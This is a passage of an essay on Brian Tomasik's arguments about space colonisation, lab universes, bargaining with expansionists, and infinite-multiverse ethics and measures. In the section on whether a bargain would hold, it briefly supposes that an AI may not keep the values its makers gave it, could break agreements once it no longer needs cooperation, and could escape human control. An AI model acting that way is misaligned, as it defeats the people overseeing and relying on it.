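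Tomasik works through this case. Suppose colonisation by aliens has a value of −1, and colonisation that humane values control has a value of −0.5. There is some probability $Q$ that humane values lose control, in which case the result is as bad as with aliens. If $Q$ is 0.5, colonisation from Earth has an expected value of

$$-1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75.$$

If humans stay at home and aliens come with probability $P$, the expected value is $-P$. Going is therefore better only if $P$ is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens. But the threshold depends on his assumptions, and would fall to 55% if humane values had a 90% chance of keeping control. He admits that calculations like this are a main reason he remains uncertain.

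### Preventing colonisation or making it less bad

A person who accepts the 70% estimate could try to make colonisation less likely or less harmful. The expected harm is $pB$, where $p$ is the probability of colonisation and $B$ is the average harm if it happens. Lowering $p$ from 50% to 49% cuts the expected harm by 2%, and so does making colonisation 2% less harmful. Reducing the harm is probably easier, because nearly everyone would prefer a kinder future and few people want to prevent colonisation.

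The two can also conflict. Preventing a nuclear war makes colonisation more likely, because civilisation survives to attempt it, but it may make the colonists less brutal. If prevention raises $p$ from 50% to 50.5% and lowers $B$ by 3%, expected harm falls by about 2%. If it lowers $B$ by only 0.5%, expected harm rises by about 0.5%. Nobody has measured the effect on brutality, so these numbers only illustrate how easily the answer changes.

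This matters to Tomasik because many of his allies work to prevent human extinction. In *How to not support extinction-risk reduction*, a 21 March post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2013) considered the reassuring possibility that their work also prevents smaller disasters that would leave a more violent civilisation behind. But he didn't know whether this was enough, and he worried that their work might do net harm. He put the probability that even people who care solely about reducing suffering should support it at only about 25–30%.

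He also worried about accidentally recruiting people to work on preventing extinction. Two friends, Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor, had pointed out that anyone he brought into effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, might end up doing that work. Mannino added that warnings about terrible futures could attract people who find the idea of space appealing. Tomasik thought this less likely, since reading *1984* doesn't make people want telescreens. Still, he concluded that it was safest to talk to people who already worked on preventing extinction. The same worry applies to lab universes, because an essay about making infinitely many of them might inspire a reader to try.

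All of this assumes that the far future matters much more than the present. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, weakens that assumption. Advanced civilisations may run many short simulations of planets like ours, so most copies of you may live in one. If you help someone now, all your copies do the same, and the help happens many times over. If you try to improve the far future, it works only for the copies on a real Earth, because the simulations stop too soon. He estimates the ratio of far-future value $L$ to short-term value $S$ as

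$$\frac{L}{S} = \frac{TD}{E/N + F}.$$

Here $T$ is how much more a unit of future experience matters, mainly because it may be more intense, and $D$ is a discount for the difficulty of influencing it. $E/N$ is the amount of sentience on Earth now and in the near term, divided by the amount in an average civilisation's future. $F$ is the share of future sentience that goes into simulating planets at about our stage. If $T$ is $10^4$, $D$ is $10^{-3}$ and $E/N$ is $10^{-30}$, then without simulations the far future matters $10^{31}$ times as much. If $F$ is $10^{-6}$, Tomasik's guess, the ratio falls to $10^7$. The far future still matters more, though he says other plausible inputs could reverse this. The calculation covers a finite region, so it doesn't reduce the stakes of a lab universe that leads to infinitely many others.

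### Bargaining with the people who want to expand

Tomasik doesn't recommend fighting space colonisation. He thinks someone will colonise space whatever he does, that stopping them would take extreme measures, and that those who develop the technology will end up with most of the power. Suffering reducers, as he calls people who share his priorities, have a tiny chance of complete victory. He would give that up for a better chance of partial success, in which the colonists go ahead but accept limits on spreading wildlife and on simulations and subroutines that suffer. A limit on lab universes would fit this compromise. Carl Shulman, a researcher who often disagrees with Tomasik, persuaded him to take this approach after some resistance.

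His argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Here betrayal could mean funding campaigns against the other side's work. If both sides do this, much of their spending cancels out, and they would have done better to give the money to something they both value.

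Because the two sides meet repeatedly, each can punish betrayal later. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which repeated the game many times, the most successful strategies were "nice", meaning that they never betrayed first. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed, while a lone betrayer got 5 and the victim 0. Against an opponent who never forgives, a betrayer gets 5 once and then 1 per round, while a cooperator keeps getting 3, so cooperating earns more points on average if the chance of another round is above one half. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't betray first, but should be ready to withdraw cooperation for a while if the other side ignores their concerns.

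Most people already care about preventing suffering, and Tomasik also fears that an aggressive campaign would make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that people who want to fill space with as much happiness as possible should also consider compromising instead of pushing only for what they want.

### Would a bargain hold?

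Suffering reducers don't have much to offer. They can promise not to obstruct colonisation, but by Tomasik's account they have little chance of stopping it, so the promise isn't worth much. They can also help think through future scenarios and offer money or political support. Their main advantage is that some of their requests are easy to grant. A person who wants trillions of happy simulated lives loses almost nothing by agreeing not to simulate torture.

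Other requests would require people to give up far more. According to the Sentience Institute's overview of Saad's report, much of the future's expected positive value lies in large simulated paradises. A ban on all sentient simulations would give that up, and Saad puts the chance that humans universally enforce one at only about 5%. Lab universes don't allow the compromise that simulations do, because their makers can't create only the happy parts. A curious physicist might give up the experiment easily, but someone who wants infinitely many happy lives would be giving up nearly everything they want. Tomasik also hopes such people will come to believe that an extra universe changes nothing in an infinite multiverse.

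Even a simple deal is hard to check. In the discussion under the Felicifia post, a member called Arepo suggested a "gentleman's agreement" in which both sides would stop opposing each other and work on a shared cause instead. Tomasik liked the idea but noted that, while you can verify that two countries have each destroyed a warhead, you can't verify that a campaigner would otherwise have spent the year working against you. Another member proposed public donations to an agreed charity, which Tomasik thought could plausibly work if both sides considered their money about equally effective. Arepo later noted that there is no reason to make such a deal with someone who is neutral about extinction, though that person might pretend to be an opponent to get one.

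Verification may be easier for lab universes than for simulations, because inspectors could look for the huge machine that the experiment would need. A sentient simulation could run on computers that look like any others, and programmers might not notice that a subroutine they wrote was suffering.

The biggest weakness of an agreement made now is that the people who make it will probably be dead before anyone can build a universe, and their successors may not feel bound by it. Tomasik makes a similar point in his simulation essay, where he cuts the expected effect of present work by a factor of about 100 because later generations may overrule it and an AI may not keep the values its makers gave it. The prisoner's dilemma argument also depends on future rounds. Once an AI or a group of colonists no longer needs anyone's cooperation, it can break the agreement without fear of punishment.

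A bargain would therefore have to change laws, institutions or the AI's own goals while the people who want limits still have some influence. Some of these changes would benefit both sides. *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, an essay collection from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce future suffering, includes proposals for international cooperation on AI and for slowing the race to build it, so that developers have more time to plan. People who want to fill the universe with happy lives also have reasons to support these proposals, because an AI that escapes human control could ruin their plans too.

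## Whether one more universe makes an infinite multiverse worse

A limit on lab universes is worth bargaining for only if an extra universe would make things worse, and Carl Shulman doubts that it would. If inflation is eternal, nature already produces infinitely many universes, so there will be infinite suffering and happiness whatever anyone does. In a comment that Tomasik quotes in his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Shulman writes that "all one might do is affect measure". A measure is a rule for assigning proportions or weights to the contents of an infinite multiverse, where counting gives no answer. Shulman adds that on various accounts new universes would leave the measure unchanged, and that other actions might affect it more.

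This objection is awkward for Tomasik because it relies on the same physics as his argument. His argument that a lab universe could lead to infinite suffering depends on eternal inflation, and if a laboratory can start eternal inflation, nature has probably started it already. He points out that new universes more clearly add to total suffering if the multiverse is finite. But in a finite multiverse, an experiment would presumably add only finitely many universes, so the suffering at stake would no longer be infinite.

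### Checkerboards and bubbles

Tomasik has a strong intuition that extra universes matter, though he says he could change his mind if counting individual universes turned out to be confused. He compares two pictures of the multiverse. The first is an infinite checkerboard. Adding squares to it would produce a board mathematically identical to the original, so nothing would seem to have changed.

In the other picture, a bubble sits over every natural number, and someone adds a second bubble over each multiple of 25. The first 100 numbers now have 104 bubbles and the first million have 1,040,000, so the density has risen from 1 to 1.04. The cardinality of the bubbles, the standard measure of the size of an infinite set, is the same as before, even though there seem to be more of them. Two sets have the same cardinality if their members can be paired off with none left over. The bubbles can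 be numbered in order, 1 to 104 for the first 100 places and so on, so they pair off with the natural numbers just as the original bubbles did.

The density also depends on the order of counting. Suppose you visit the numbers in the order 25, 1, 50, 2, 75, 3 and so on, alternating between multiples of 25 and the rest. You still reach every number exactly once, but half of your stops now have two bubbles, so the density is 1.5. Other orders give any density from 1 to 2. This looks like a trick because the natural numbers have an obvious order, but universes that have separated from each other have no obvious order.

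Tomasik's argument has another problem, which he doesn't mention. A second bubble over 25 raises the density because it shares a place with the first. A lab universe makes its own space, so creating one is more like adding a new number with a single bubble over it, which leaves the density at 1. That is closer to the checkerboard than Tomasik would like. The only support left for his intuition is that all the old universes still exist and a new one has been added.

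### How much a laboratory could add

In his 1997 book *The Inflationary Universe*, which Tomasik quotes, Guth saw "no chance that laboratory production of universes could compete" with natural production, because eternal inflation multiplies universes on time scales as short as $10^{-37}$ seconds, while an advanced civilisation takes billions of years to develop. But he added that a lab universe would start its own chain of eternal inflation, and that its creators might find a way to make the process more efficient.

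As an illustration, suppose that universes multiply by a factor of $e$ every $\tau = 10^{-37}$ seconds, and that a laboratory starts a chain $t_0 = 13.8$ billion years after a natural one. That delay is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds. At any later time $t$, the size of the laboratory's chain relative to the natural one is

$$\frac{e^{(t-t_0)/\tau}}{e^{t/\tau}} = e^{-t_0/\tau} \approx e^{-4 \times 10^{54}}.$$

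The laboratory's chain of universes remains a constant share of the total as the total grows. That share is extremely small but above zero, whereas the share of any single universe approaches zero.

This calculation counts every universe that has formed by a common time and then lets that time go to infinity. Cosmologists call this the proper-time measure, and it has a well-known problem called the youngness paradox. Universes multiply so quickly that almost all that exist at any moment have only just formed. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), observers who live even one minute sooner after their big bang would therefore be overwhelmingly more common than we are. Younger universes might each hold fewer observers, but surely not few enough to offset a factor of $\exp(10^{60})$, and the paper concludes that this rules the measure out. The reason to distrust the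 calculation is thus the same rapid growth that makes the laboratory's share so tiny.

Physicists have proposed several replacements. The scale-factor measure counts by how far space has stretched instead of by how many seconds have passed. Space has stretched by a factor of very roughly $10^{27}$ since a hot big bang at the grand unified scale, or $10^{81}$ in volume, so a chain begun now would have a share of around $10^{-81}$, which is tiny but enormously larger than before. *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (2008) gives older universes an exponential bonus to offset the penalty. The causal diamond measure counts only what lies within the causal reach of a single path through spacetime, so a universe behind a closed neck wouldn't count for a path that stays on our side.

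None of these measures is generally accepted. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) says that the scale-factor and causal diamond measures have considerable difficulties of their own, though milder than the youngness paradox. One is that they can imply that most observers are Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly by random fluctuation and have false memories. The problem was still open in February 2026, when Azhar, Guth and Namjoo set it aside in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. They expect their method for testing theories to apply to infinite universes once someone adopts a solution.

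Shulman's suggestion that new universes might leave the measure unchanged has some support in physics. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* explains that, under that measure, the relative probabilities don't depend on how inflation began. The fastest-growing kind of false vacuum soon dominates, and every chain settles into the same mix of universes. If 3 in 10 natural universes are terrible, then 3 in 10 of the laboratory's will be too, and the overall proportion won't change. A chain's mix could differ if it started at too low an energy to produce the full variety of physical laws, as Linde thinks many laboratory universes would. But that chain would also grow more slowly, so its share would shrink towards zero.

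Even if cosmologists agreed on a measure, it might not settle the moral question. They want one to work out what an observer should expect to see. A universe's tiny measure doesn't lessen the pain of someone in agony there, so Shulman needs a further reason to think that moral importance depends on measure.

### Judging an act by what it adds

The claim that nobody can add to infinite suffering also causes problems for the rest of ethics. In standard cardinal arithmetic, infinity plus any finite number is the same infinity. If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, its total value is the same whether you cause another holocaust or prevent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis, and thinks any theory that implies it is absurd.

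Shulman's appeal to measure lets someone believe that ordinary kindness matters and lab universes don't, but only by caring about the proportion of suffering in the multiverse. An infinite multiverse would contain infinitely many people almost exactly like you, who make much the same choices. If you all help someone, the proportion of suffering falls slightly, but it doesn't change if you all start new chains with the usual mix of universes. Tomasik concedes that making universes may be a less efficient way to affect the multiverse than actions that near-copies repeat everywhere. However, if a country's population and its number of torture victims both doubled, few people would say that nothing bad had happened, even though the proportion of victims stayed the same.

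In *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*, Vinding proposes judging an act by the difference it makes, which is called the causal approach. He represents a universe with infinitely many instances of intense suffering as a ball and compares two cases. In the first, someone creates an identical ball and leaves the original as it was. In the second, the same person creates the ball where nothing exists. Under cardinal arithmetic, the first act changes nothing and the second takes the total from zero to infinity. Vinding finds this implausible because the act and its result are the same in both cases. He would count only the added ball, which he calls the "delta universe", so he judges the two acts equally bad.

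Vinding also imagines an Earth with an infinite past full of holocausts and only a hundred years left before a peaceful end. Its people would be right to work on preventing holocausts in those hundred years, even though the total over all time would be infinite either way. He sees no difference between suffering that is out of reach in space and suffering that is out of reach in the past.
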